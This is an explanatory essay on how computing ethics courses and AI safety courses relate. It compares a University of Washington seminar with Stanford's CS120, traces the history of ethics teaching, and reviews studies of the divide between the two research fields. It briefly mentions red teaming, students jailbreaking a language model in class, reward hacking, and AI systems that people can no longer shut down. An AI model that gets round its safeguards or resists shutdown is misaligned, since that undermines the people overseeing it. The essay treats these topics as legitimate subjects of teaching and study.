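# Tech Ethics and AI Safety in Computing Education: How the Two Kinds of Teaching Relate

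## What tech ethics and AI safety courses teach, and where they came from

Tech ethics courses, also called computing ethics courses, cover the moral and social consequences of computing and the duties of the people who build it. Computing departments have taught the subject since the 1970s, most often in a single course where students read about privacy, work, property and professional conduct and then debate cases. AI safety courses are about preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control. Most of them date from 2022 or later, though a few seminars existed earlier.

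AI ethics is the part of tech ethics that deals with how AI affects people, mainly in matters of fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and power. The term also refers to the research field behind that part. Some AI safety courses cover these topics too, so a course's weekly schedule is a better guide to its content than its title.

### Two courses, week by week

The left-hand column below follows the schedule in the University of Washington's *Computer Ethics* (2026) for CSE 480, a seminar that James Weichert taught from January to March 2026. The right-hand column follows Stanford University's (2025) schedule for CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, from the previous autumn. Max Lamparth created CS120 and teaches it. According to a Stanford University biography, he is a postdoctoral fellow who researches the interpretability and robustness of AI systems. Both courses meet twice a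 week in quarters of about ten weeks, so their schedules line up fairly well.

| Week | Washington, CSE 480 (Winter 2026) | Stanford, CS120 (Fall 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short history of technology and its losers; who writes code | What "safe AI" means; optional machine learning refresher |
| 2 | Amazon's checkout-free store as a data system; what data is | Reward functions and human preferences; how to encode preferences in AI |
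| 3 | The politics of data; classification and its harms | Validating AI systems (guest); the effect of training data |
| 4 | Machine morality and self-driving cars; where tech's money comes from | Present needs for AI safety; social-choice theory for engineers (guest) |
| 5 | Gender, race and design; privacy | AI and mental health (guests from OpenAI); red teaming, meaning attacks on a system to find its weaknesses |
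| 6 | Governing algorithms; whether social media firms are platforms or publishers | Interpretability; formal methods and safe human-AI interaction |
| 7 | Content moderation and free speech; writing the history of a technology | What intelligence is and whether it wants anything; jailbreaks (guest from Anthropic) |
| 8 | How generative AI works; whether its spread matters | Evaluating AI systems and AI governance; a science of model behavior (guest) |
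| 9 | Warfare | Scalable oversight, meaning supervision of AI on work that people struggle to check; guest lecture by Deb Raji |
| 10 | Imagined futures; what graduates can do | Thanksgiving, then optional project sessions |

Weichert's students read journalism, book chapters and older essays from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technology and society shape each other. On the first day they read an essay on telephone area codes, an article about switchboard operators who lost their jobs to automation, and a defense of the Luddites. In week two they compare two shoppers' accounts of Amazon's cashierless store, where one felt like a thief and the other was relieved that for once nobody suspected her of stealing. In week three they read Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", in which Winner argues that a technology's design can fix social relations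 in place regardless of how people later use it.

Week four is the closest to a philosophy class. Students try the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors choose whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting somebody. Then they read a critique by the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques, who argues that an algorithm, unlike a single driver's choice, is a policy that thousands of cars will carry out. An answer that looks fine in one case may, across all those cars, produce a pattern that favors some kinds of people over others, and Jaques thinks we should judge that pattern.

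According to the University of Washington's *Syllabus* for the Spring 2026 run, again taught by Weichert, each day's reading takes about two hours. Students post a short written response the night before class and spend most of the session in discussion. There are no exams. To pass, students must complete at least 16 of these responses, reply to classmates on three different days, miss no more than four sessions and pass the course project. They may not use generative AI for the daily posts, and in return the staff promise to grade everything themselves. The course carries two credits and is graded only as credit or no credit, according to the university's catalog entry for the *Computer Ethics Seminar*.

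In the University of Washington's *Course Project*, students write about one technology all quarter. They write first as a "technologist", explaining to a general reader how it works. They then write as a "scholar", describing how it came to exist and whom its makers overlooked, and as a "citizen", weighing its effects and proposing who should change what. Each of these parts is 400 to 1,000 words long. In an optional fourth part, students make something, such as a counter-design or a mock-up that shows a bias.

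CS120 feels like a different kind of education, with readings that are mainly technical AI research papers and some news articles. Lamparth gives a weekly quiz on the lectures and required readings, which students have seven days to submit. The final project counts for a third of the grade, and two peer reviews of other students' projects count for a twelfth. An A starts at 89 percent. The project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so a student with little programming experience can pass. But the examples Lamparth points students toward are papers at AI conferences and workshops.

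Each teacher's grading scheme fits their goals. Weichert wants students to be able to describe technological harms in "the language of critical perspectives" and to see themselves as both subjects and creators of technical systems, and it is hard to see how a quiz would test that. Lamparth wants students to be able to assess safety research and contribute to it.

The two courses overlap in places. In week eight at Washington, students read an essay by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas on whether machines can learn how to behave, and in class they jailbreak a language model (trick it into breaking its own rules) and then try to align it. A week later they read about the dispute between Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, and the AI company Anthropic over military use of its Claude model. Lamparth's course description includes fairness and the limits of data. He also attaches a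 note, which most Washington students would recognize, that white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something as final) and on longtermism, the view that people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He asks students to consider how an author's social position informs the author's views.

Weichert's schedule has no session on humans losing control of AI systems or on extinction, and Lamparth's has none on jobs, advertising money or social media platforms. The safety schedule also changes faster. In 2024 it included a guest session titled "Multivalue Alignment and AI Ethics" and a class on the trouble with treating AI as a person (Stanford University, 2024). The 2025 schedule dropped both titles and added mental health and social choice. Governance had its own guest session in 2024 but shared a class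 with the evaluation of AI systems in 2025.

### The words the courses use

Seven terms carry most of the load in these courses, and the traditions share fewer of them than one might expect.

*Fairness* means that a system does not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of who they are. Computer scientists usually turn this into a condition they can measure, but several reasonable conditions conflict. Under demographic parity, a model that approves loans must approve the same share of applicants in every group. Under equalized odds, it must approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in every group, and likewise for those who would not. Suppose a share *p* of a group would repay, and the model approves a share *T* of those who would repay and a share *F* of those who would not. The group's approval rate is then *Tp + F(1 − p)*, or *F + (T − F)p*. If two groups have the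 same *T* and *F* but different *p*, their approval rates match only when *T = F*. The model is then useless to the lender, because it approves applicants equally often whether or not they would repay. Someone therefore has to choose which condition to give up, and that choice cannot be made on engineering grounds alone.

*Privacy* is people's control over what others learn about them and how others use it. CSE 480 students read about it mainly as a problem of inference, since pieces of data that are harmless on their own can together reveal a pregnancy or a political view. The best-known technical version is differential privacy, in which a database adds random noise to its answers so that they are nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the database.

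*Accountability* means that some identifiable person or organization must explain a system's decisions, answer for them and put harm right.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its designers or users intend. This is difficult because people struggle to state those goals exactly. Developers therefore often use human judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to score the system's outputs, and then train the system to score well. The second week of CS120 covers this, including the question of whose judgments to use.

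*Robustness* means that a system behaves properly even when inputs are unusual or designed to make it fail. A jailbreak is a failure of robustness. *Interpretability* is the effort to work out why a model produces its outputs, often by examining its internal computations.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The term covers causes such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can no longer shut down, and its use varies a good deal from course to course.

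A *stand-alone course* is a full course devoted to ethics or to safety, such as CSE 480 or CS120. An *embedded module* is one or two class sessions on ethics inside an existing technical course, such as a discussion of biased training data in a machine learning class. An *elective* is a course that students may choose but their degree doesn't require, so a stand-alone course can be elective in one department and compulsory in another. Electives on ethics or safety mostly reach students who already care about the subject.

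### From computers and society to computer ethics

Courses on computers and society existed by the 1970s, though they were broad and a little loose. A student might read about automation and jobs one week, data banks the next, and then Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Weizenbaum had written an early chatbot and, alarmed by how people had taken to it, argued that there are things computers ought not to do. The book is still on Weichert's list as optional reading.

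Two texts published in 1985 gave the subject a method. In one of them, "What Is Computer Ethics?", the philosopher James Moor argued that computers need their own ethics, while railways, for example, did not, because computers are "logically malleable". People can shape them to do anything they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Computers therefore keep making it possible to do things that no rule or custom covers, a gap Moor called a policy vacuum. Filling it means working out what the policy should be, which often requires clearing up a conceptual muddle first. For example, before anyone can say how the law should protect a computer program, they have to decide whether a program is more like an idea, a written work or a process, and existing concepts do not settle it.

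Deborah Johnson's textbook *Computer Ethics* came out the same year. Johnson saw less novelty in the problems computers raised and treated them as new versions of old moral problems. A question about a company's database was still a question about privacy, and could draw on existing philosophical work. The book starts with ethical theory, then covers professional duty, liability for faulty programs, privacy, power and the ownership of software. Computing ethics courses covered roughly the same topics for a generation.

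Moor and Johnson kept the topics of the computers-and-society course and added argument, which meant defining the problem, stating a principle, and testing it against cases. They mostly dropped the sweeping social forecasts about what computers were doing to civilization.

### Codes and accreditation

Professional bodies influenced the subject differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, adopted a code of conduct in 1972 and rewrote it in 1992 and 2018. ABET, which accredits American engineering and computing programs, came to require ethics content, and the ACM and its sister society, the IEEE, added it to their model curricula. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to comply as a single stand-alone course that covered the necessary hours and topics.

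Accreditation made ethics hard to drop from a crowded degree and shaped what teachers taught. Doore and colleagues sort the older teaching into lessons on professionalism (honesty, intellectual property, conflicts of interest), case studies of past disasters, and debates over hypothetical dilemmas such as the runaway trolley. Johnson's chapters on duty and liability fit this teaching well, but Moor's question about what to do where no rule exists fits it badly, since a code of ethics is a set of rules.

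Doore and colleagues make two criticisms of this teaching that seem fair. It isn't clear that students who have analyzed someone else's disaster can tell when they are about to cause their own, and a developer can follow every rule in the code of ethics and still build something that hurts people. They also report interviews in which computing faculty and department chairs cited the accreditors to explain why they did not put more time and money into ethics. So the accreditation requirement that kept ethics in the degree seems to have also limited the resources it received.

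Richard Blumenthal reviewed the catalogs of 500 American bachelor's programs in computer science. In 45 percent, students had to take a course on society, ethics and the profession in the computing department. Another 7 percent required a technology-focused ethics course taught by philosophers, and the remaining programs, nearly half, required neither.

By then, researchers were also studying how ethics was taught. In *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, Brown, Xie and colleagues reviewed papers published in the ACM's computing education venues through 2022 and found at least 40 years of such research. Most of the 100 papers they selected did not define "ethics".

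### The boom after 2016

Tech ethics teaching grew quickly in the mid-2010s. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) attributes this to public failures of algorithmic systems, calls within computer science to rethink professional responsibility, and a growing suspicion that what students learned in separate ethics courses did not carry over to their technical work.

Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, started an open spreadsheet of tech ethics syllabi around this time, adding her own class and posting the link. In an account preserved by the Civic Tech Field Guide, *I started a Google spreadsheet to track links to tech ethics syllabi*, she recalls that a couple of months later *The New York Times* wrote about such classes, largely as something new that scandals had brought about. Many of the courses on her list had existed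 for years, so the boom, though real, was partly people noticing older courses. By January 2021 the list held 259 courses.

In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020) analyzed 115 syllabi. Their study is still the usual reference for what these courses contained just before generative AI. The most common topics were law and policy, privacy and surveillance, philosophical frameworks, justice and inequality, and the effects of algorithms. Teachers mostly wanted students to spot an ethical problem in a realistic scenario, consider it from several perspectives, apply a rule or theory to it, and argue for a position in writing.

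The study used only syllabi, from a list that anyone could add to, so it can't show how many departments taught the subject or what happened in the classroom. Instructors who share their syllabi may well be the more committed ones. Still, the study is very good evidence of what these teachers thought worth teaching. Their courses differed from the accreditation-era course mainly in emphasis. Teachers kept the scenarios, the ethical theories and the seminar format, but law, inequality and institutional power replaced the professional code at the center, which brought back much of the 1970s course. CSE 480 belongs to this generation of courses. Its students read Winner and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, and no session is about a code of ethics.

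The suspicion that lessons from separate ethics courses did not carry over led to the embedded module, which Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program made popular. It dropped the long reading list and the term-length project so that students would meet an ethical question alongside the technique that raised it. Modules have spread unevenly. Dougherty, who teaches at West Point, finds them concentrated in machine learning, data science, human-computer interaction, software engineering and introductory programming, and knows of none built around the classic theorems on what computers cannot compute.

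### Electives on AI

AI ethics electives expanded one chapter of the tech ethics course into a full course. They filled a gap, since a research team found in 2019 that only 12 percent of technical machine learning courses had any ethics content. A student who wanted to learn how a model comes to discriminate usually had to look elsewhere.

Some of these electives are as technical as any other course in the department. The University of Chicago's *Engineering for Ethics, Privacy, and Fairness in Computer Systems* (2026) covers the design and implementation of systems, with examples ranging from large language models to web tracking. Courses of this type kept fairness, privacy and accountability and added measurement, but mostly dropped software ownership, workplace honesty and whistleblowing, which were staples of the professional course.

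Alignment electives came later, but they did not clearly grow out of the earlier courses. Berkeley ran a graduate seminar on safety and control for artificial general intelligence in 2018. After that, much of the early teaching happened outside degree programs, in reading groups that used Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum from 2021 and in Dan Hendrycks's online Intro to ML Safety from 2022. Departments followed after ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Elad Hazan's list of past courses at Princeton, *Teaching*, includes an advanced seminar on AI safety and alignment from Fall 2023, covering AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game theory. The list also includes courses on optimization, control and machine learning theory, which suggests that the subject came from those fields.

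By 2025 AI safety courses were no longer rare, and Harvard and Stanford both had one. The company Thinking Machines gave students in UC San Diego's *Safety in Generative AI* (2025) access to its model-training service. The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* runs for one week, with lectures in the morning and labs in the afternoon. Grading tends to favor what students build. In UMass Amherst's *AI Alignment*, the final project counts for 40 percent of the grade and programming assignments for 20. Short in-class quizzes count for another 20, because students may use generative AI for everything else.

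Alignment electives are taught much like AI ethics electives, with recent papers, experiments on real models and a final research project, and both cover robustness and interpretability. But alignment electives include little of the law, philosophy and social history that tech ethics teachers had spent decades collecting, and they mostly leave out ethical dilemmas and professional codes. Most of their teachers came from machine learning and had never taught this material, so they did not discard it. Their students also study a question that tech ethics teachers had seldom asked, which is what happens if a very capable system pursues something nobody intended. The research fields behind the two kinds of course had also developed largely apart. A few courses, including one at MIT, now deliberately teach both.

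### The position in 2025 and 2026

Ethics teaching is still far from universal in computing degrees. Dougherty cites two recent counts of American programs. In one, 33 percent of 250 programs required a stand-alone computing ethics course. In the other, 55 percent of 100 programs required some ethics teaching, including ethics taught within technical courses. The samples differ, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough measure of how much ethics is now taught this way.

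For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) collected program pages from 569 institutions. They found 73 AI majors in April 2026, up from 62 at the end of January. Of the 66 majors whose requirements they could analyze, 37.9 percent required a course in AI ethics, as did 24.1 percent of 87 AI minors. Their scheme for sorting courses has a category for "Responsible/Ethical AI" but none for safety or alignment, so a required safety course would have to go under ethics or "miscellaneous". The lack of a separate category suggests that there were too few required safety courses to be worth counting separately.

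The nearest thing to a successor to the study of course content by Fiesler and colleagues is much smaller. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions, 18 of them for graduate courses. The team used a language model to identify themes, but checked its counts by hand because they were unreliable, and one even exceeded the number of syllabi. Among the graduate courses, 10 focused on fairness, 8 on ethics, 5 on transparency and 4 on accountability. "Justice" was among the least common themes. The most popular main text, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, was used in only 4 of the 24 courses, so there is hardly a shared canon.

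The other themes that Andrews and colleagues list include robustness, explainability, governance and power, but not alignment or catastrophic risk. This absence may partly reflect how they found syllabi. They relied in part on searches for phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus", which would bring up few safety courses and tilt the sample toward fairness. Still, 75 percent of the courses they found cover AI explicitly, and one might have expected alignment to appear in those at least as a side topic by 2025.

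*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) is a smaller study of how the parts of a course fit together. It maps six AI-related courses in depth, several of them from the authors' own university in Charlotte, North Carolina. All six dealt with harms such as bias, surveillance and lost jobs. The courses with strong algorithmic content explained more clearly how a harm comes about but gave less attention to governance and to the settings in which people use the system. The courses with strong social criticism discussed the harms at length but often left the mechanism unexplained. The courses that best combined the two built an assignment around a single case or project and had students trace it from the technical system to the harm it did. Six courses are too few to show how common these patterns are, and the authors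 call their findings early.

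## How far apart the two research fields are

A course that connects a technical failure to the harm it does has to take readings from two research fields, AI ethics and AI safety, whose members often treat each other as rivals. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both fields to the same older subjects (the ethics of technology, STS and safety engineering) and dates their growth to the mid-2010s, when organizations began putting AI systems to practical use. Since 2018, AI ethics researchers have had two conferences of their own, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AI safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to their subject. They publish at general machine learning conferences, in preprints, on laboratories' websites and on forums such as LessWrong.

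### The quarrel over priorities

The best-known complaint against AI safety is that it distracts people from harms that are already happening. In 2023 Elon Musk and other technologists signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, managing director Sarah Myers West objects that the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, also answered the letter. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls the harms "real and present" and traces them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. On that view, worrying about the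 goals of future machines also draws attention away from the responsibility of today's companies.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* later that year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed the harms they had in mind, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), but by then she aimed it at AI companies that advertise their products as dangerous to humanity.

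The fullest reply is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by seven philosophers and policy researchers (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025). It restates the complaint as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk brings hype and investment to AI, gives technology executives the leading voice in policy, lets companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

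Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. The success of ChatGPT explains the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI investment in 2023 more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, also dominated policy debates, and they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that public attention is not fixed, and that worry about one kind of AI risk may spill over into others. They concede that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which may do little against the failures that concern someone worried about extinction.

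Most of this shows only that the distraction is unproven, not that it doesn't happen, and one governor's signatures are weak evidence either way. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested for this distraction more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

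The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and people still rated AI as more capable of causing these harms than extinction, and more likely to. The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, since people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop was on the edge of statistical significance, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

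There is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make the public stop caring about bias. But the critics also claim that the two subjects compete for resources, since a grant, a lectureship or a class hour that goes to one can't go to the other. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Swoboda and colleagues measured this competition.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers the critics with a different argument, based on a rule of risk management. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has, by his rough count, one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. Anyone who wants to set aside the worry about extinction therefore has to be extraordinarily sure that it won't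 happen. Price knows that the rule could justify worrying about anything if the imagined disaster is big enough, but he thinks this objection fails for AI because leading AI scientists put the chance of disaster well above tiny.

This is where the two sides really disagree. Bender calls the companies' warnings "unsubstantiated claims of power", and someone who agrees with her will not accept expert estimates of extinction risk as a reason for anything. Price's rule is to keep the risk in view, but it doesn't specify how much of a budget or syllabus the risk deserves.

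### The complaint that ethics is too vague to build

Engineers complain that AI ethics researchers criticize whole social systems and make recommendations that are hard for a machine learning team to act on. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the scoping argument. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right, but an engineer can't tell from it what to change in a model's design or training.

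Some ethics research supports the complaint. Roytburg and Miller cite a review by Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice*, which gives five reasons why guidelines for responsible AI have so little effect. Three are that the guidelines are abstract, the values in them conflict, and success is hard to measure. More precise wording would not fix the other two, which are that different teams build different parts of a system and that few people inside companies argue for the guidelines or answer for ignoring them.

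Other researchers also put much of the blame on organizations. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster lists four barriers, among them the belief that technology is neutral and staff who lack the power to act. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines the fairly concrete recommendation to involve the people a system affects in developing it. Companies consult people, but mostly in the usual ways that suit their business, and commercial interests discourage them from going further.

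The charge of vagueness applies to some parts of the field much more than others. Demographic parity and equalized odds, the two fairness conditions defined earlier, can each be written in a line of algebra, and the difficulty is choosing between them. Safety researchers face a similar problem when they ask for a system "aligned with human values", because someone has to decide whose values count and how to combine them. The scoping argument seems strongest against proposals about power and institutions, but these are mostly addressed to legislators and managers, so it is a little odd to criticize them for not being written as code.

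### Who writes papers with whom

Arguments in magazines and on social media may make the two fields look further apart than they are. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance by looking at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve machine learning, language processing, ethics and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of these were irrelevant, so they used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

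A paper that matched only safety terms was labeled pure safety, one that matched only ethics terms was labeled pure ethics, and one that matched both was labeled mixed. Only 9.5 percent of papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, then linked co-authors in a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Their main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field.

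But 2,328 of those 4,564 regular authors, or 51 percent, count as mixed because they have published on both sides. The fields probably still look so closed because of how Roytburg and Miller did the counting. They report that 73.5 percent of collaborations involving a safety researcher are with another safety researcher, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2 percent. If *x* collaborations cross between the fields, then about 2.77*x* lie inside safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14*x* inside ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318). The share that stays inside a field is then 4.92*x* out of 5.92*x*, or 83.1 percent. This matches the published total exactly, which leaves no collaborations for a third group of mixed authors.

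Leaving out the mixed authors would not produce this number either. A paper counts in the record of everyone who wrote it, so someone who has published only in one field cannot have written a paper with someone who has published only in the other. Without mixed authors, the share inside one field would be 100 percent. The calculation must have assigned each mixed author to one field, presumably the one where they had published more.

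The 83.1 percent that Roytburg and Miller report is better read as the share of collaborations between people who lean toward the same field. They describe these people as "exclusively focused" on one field, which can't be right. The pattern is still strong, since random pairing would give about half, but it doesn't mean that the two groups never work together.

The mixed label also has problems, because a single stray term is enough to trigger it. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, and "AI governance" and "misinformation" are on the ethics list. A paper about explaining a refused loan to the applicant can therefore match the safety list, and a proposal for regulating dangerous models can match the ethics list. Some of the 2,328 have probably never thought of themselves as working in both fields. Others may be senior researchers who put their names on papers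 by students with different interests.

The evidence that a few people hold the two fields together is weak, because nearly all of the concentration comes from a few very prolific people who connect researchers across the whole network, as they would in most sciences. Roytburg and Miller's abstract says that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their results rank authors, not papers. The 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors are on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the figure was 86.4 percent. For the top 1 percent of authors, it was 58.0 percent with the real labels and 52.9 percent with shuffled ones.

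The co-authorship network shows a real but small gap between the two fields. Five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics are connected this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

### Four ways of treating the other field

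Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University studied what researchers in each field write about the other, which co-authorship does not show. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, posted in March 2026 and since revised, they collected 3,555 papers. About half came from FAccT and AIES, and the rest came from an earlier review of safety research, 35 laboratories and research groups, and some individual authors.

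They had a language model score every paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. *Integration* is how fully it combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. Combining high or low scores on the two scales gives four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,392 (95.4%) |
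| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

A coexisting paper covers both ethics and safety concerns without discussing where they conflict. A bridging paper discusses the conflict and looks for shared problems. A confrontational paper is written mainly to discredit the other side.

The 95.4 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because the model was instructed to give a paper the lowest engagement score if it never addresses the other field *as a field*, however much its subject overlaps. An ethics paper on how human feedback shapes a chatbot counts as disengaged if it never mentions safety research, and so does a safety paper on making image classifiers more robust if it never mentions ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but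 the scoring also counts papers that simply don't mention the other field. Most papers in any science are about their own problem, and there is no comparison with other pairs of fields, such as how often economists discuss sociology as a field. The figure does show that papers in either field rarely discuss the other explicitly.

The scoring is also somewhat shaky. Human raters checked 272 of the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report their agreement with the model as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

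κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance matters when almost everything falls in one category, because two raters who each called 95 percent of papers "low" at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time. Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At first it was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is middling. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the raters saw the model's reasons, but those reasons may have swayed them, so the lower numbers are the better guide to independent agreement. If the model had misclassified 2 percent of the disengaged papers, that would be 68 papers, more than all the bridging ones.

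With that caution, the two rare modes come mostly from different fields. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from the ethics conferences, while 38 of the 59 bridging papers come from the safety side. These counts are not enough to show that ethics researchers are more confrontational, because critical essays are a normal kind of paper at FAccT and AIES, whereas safety researchers do much of their arguing in blog posts, which the collection leaves out.

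### Where the fields meet

Papers that deal with both fields mostly discuss which values AI systems should serve, how systems can learn those values from people, and who should govern the resulting systems. This makes sense because ethics researchers have written a great deal about whose judgments a reward model should learn from.

How to anticipate and frame catastrophe is another common subject of debate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found it in 44 percent of the bridging papers, 44 percent of the confrontational ones, and 21 percent of the coexisting ones. That is about 55 papers, which is few for a dispute that gets so much press coverage.

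Distrust of evaluations is also common to both fields. About three quarters of the papers in the three rare modes, from either field, are about what a test of an AI system can establish. In ethics, Eriksson and colleagues observe that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. In safety, Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a "not". Both complaints are about measurements that may not measure what they are supposed to, and a class could read the two papers together with little preparation.

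The two fields have the least contact in technical work, especially on robustness, which is the subject of none of the 59 bridging papers. This is partly because, under the instructions given to the model, showing how a lack of robustness leads to discrimination is not enough to count as integration. The ethics half of the collection does include 30 such papers, on systems that stop being fair when the data change or contain outliers, which is a failure of both robustness and fairness.

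Discrimination appears as a risk in 42 to 50 percent of papers in the three rare modes, compared with 35 percent of disengaged papers. Techniques for measuring or reducing unfairness appear in 18 to 25 percent of the rare-mode papers, compared with 30 percent of disengaged papers. These differences are not statistically significant, but they fit the general pattern of authors citing the other field's concerns more readily than they use its methods.

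### From papers to courses

Neither study was about teaching, so they are most useful for judging what readings a teacher has to choose from. A ten-week course might need twenty or thirty readings, so the 59 bridging papers would be enough for two such courses, but none of them covers robustness. For a week on that topic, the teacher would have to find a robustness paper and a fairness paper and explain the connection in class.

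The gap between the two fields is not much of a problem for teaching. Two papers whose authors ignore each other can make a good pair of readings, and students can connect them on their own. Deb Raji, best known for her work on auditing algorithms, did not need to write a paper with Lamparth to give a guest lecture in CS120.

The studies are less informative about tech ethics courses than about electives on AI, because much of what tech ethics students read comes from neither field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labeled 843 of the ethics papers, nearly half, as dealing with bias in automated decisions, but only 15 as dealing with lost jobs or lower wages and 22 with software that manages or watches workers. Washington's CSE 480 covers lost jobs on its first day, and much of its reading is journalism and books that no search of conference proceedings would find. CSE 480 differs from CS120 partly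 because AI ethics differs from AI safety, but also because CSE 480 is a seminar about technology in society and CS120 is a course about AI research.

Nobody knows how many of the 2,328 people counted as having published on both sides hold teaching posts, or how many were counted because of one stray keyword. The pool of possible teachers may therefore be smaller than that number.

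## Individual and collective responsibility: where catastrophic risk fits

A student may finish an essay on a biased loan model wondering what she should do at work, and one on human extinction wondering what an industry or a legislature should do. Engineering ethicists have distinguished these two kinds of question since 1980. *Microethics* is about individual engineers' decisions and their relations inside the profession, while *macroethics* is about the profession's collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology. Whether a teacher treats catastrophic risk as a microethical or a macroethical problem affects what students think they can do about it.

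### Ladd's distinction and Herkert's three frames

The philosopher John Ladd brought the terms "micro-ethical" and "macro-ethical" into professional ethics in a 1980 essay attacking codes of conduct, borrowing the prefixes from economics. For Ladd, micro-ethical problems arise between a professional and particular people, such as a client, colleague or employer. Macro-ethical problems face the members of a profession as a group, in their relation to society. He held that professionals answer to the same morality as everybody else, so a profession that called its disciplinary rules a code of ethics was being "at once pretentious and sanctimonious". He also thought that codes drew professionals' attention to micro-ethical problems and away from macro-ethical ones.

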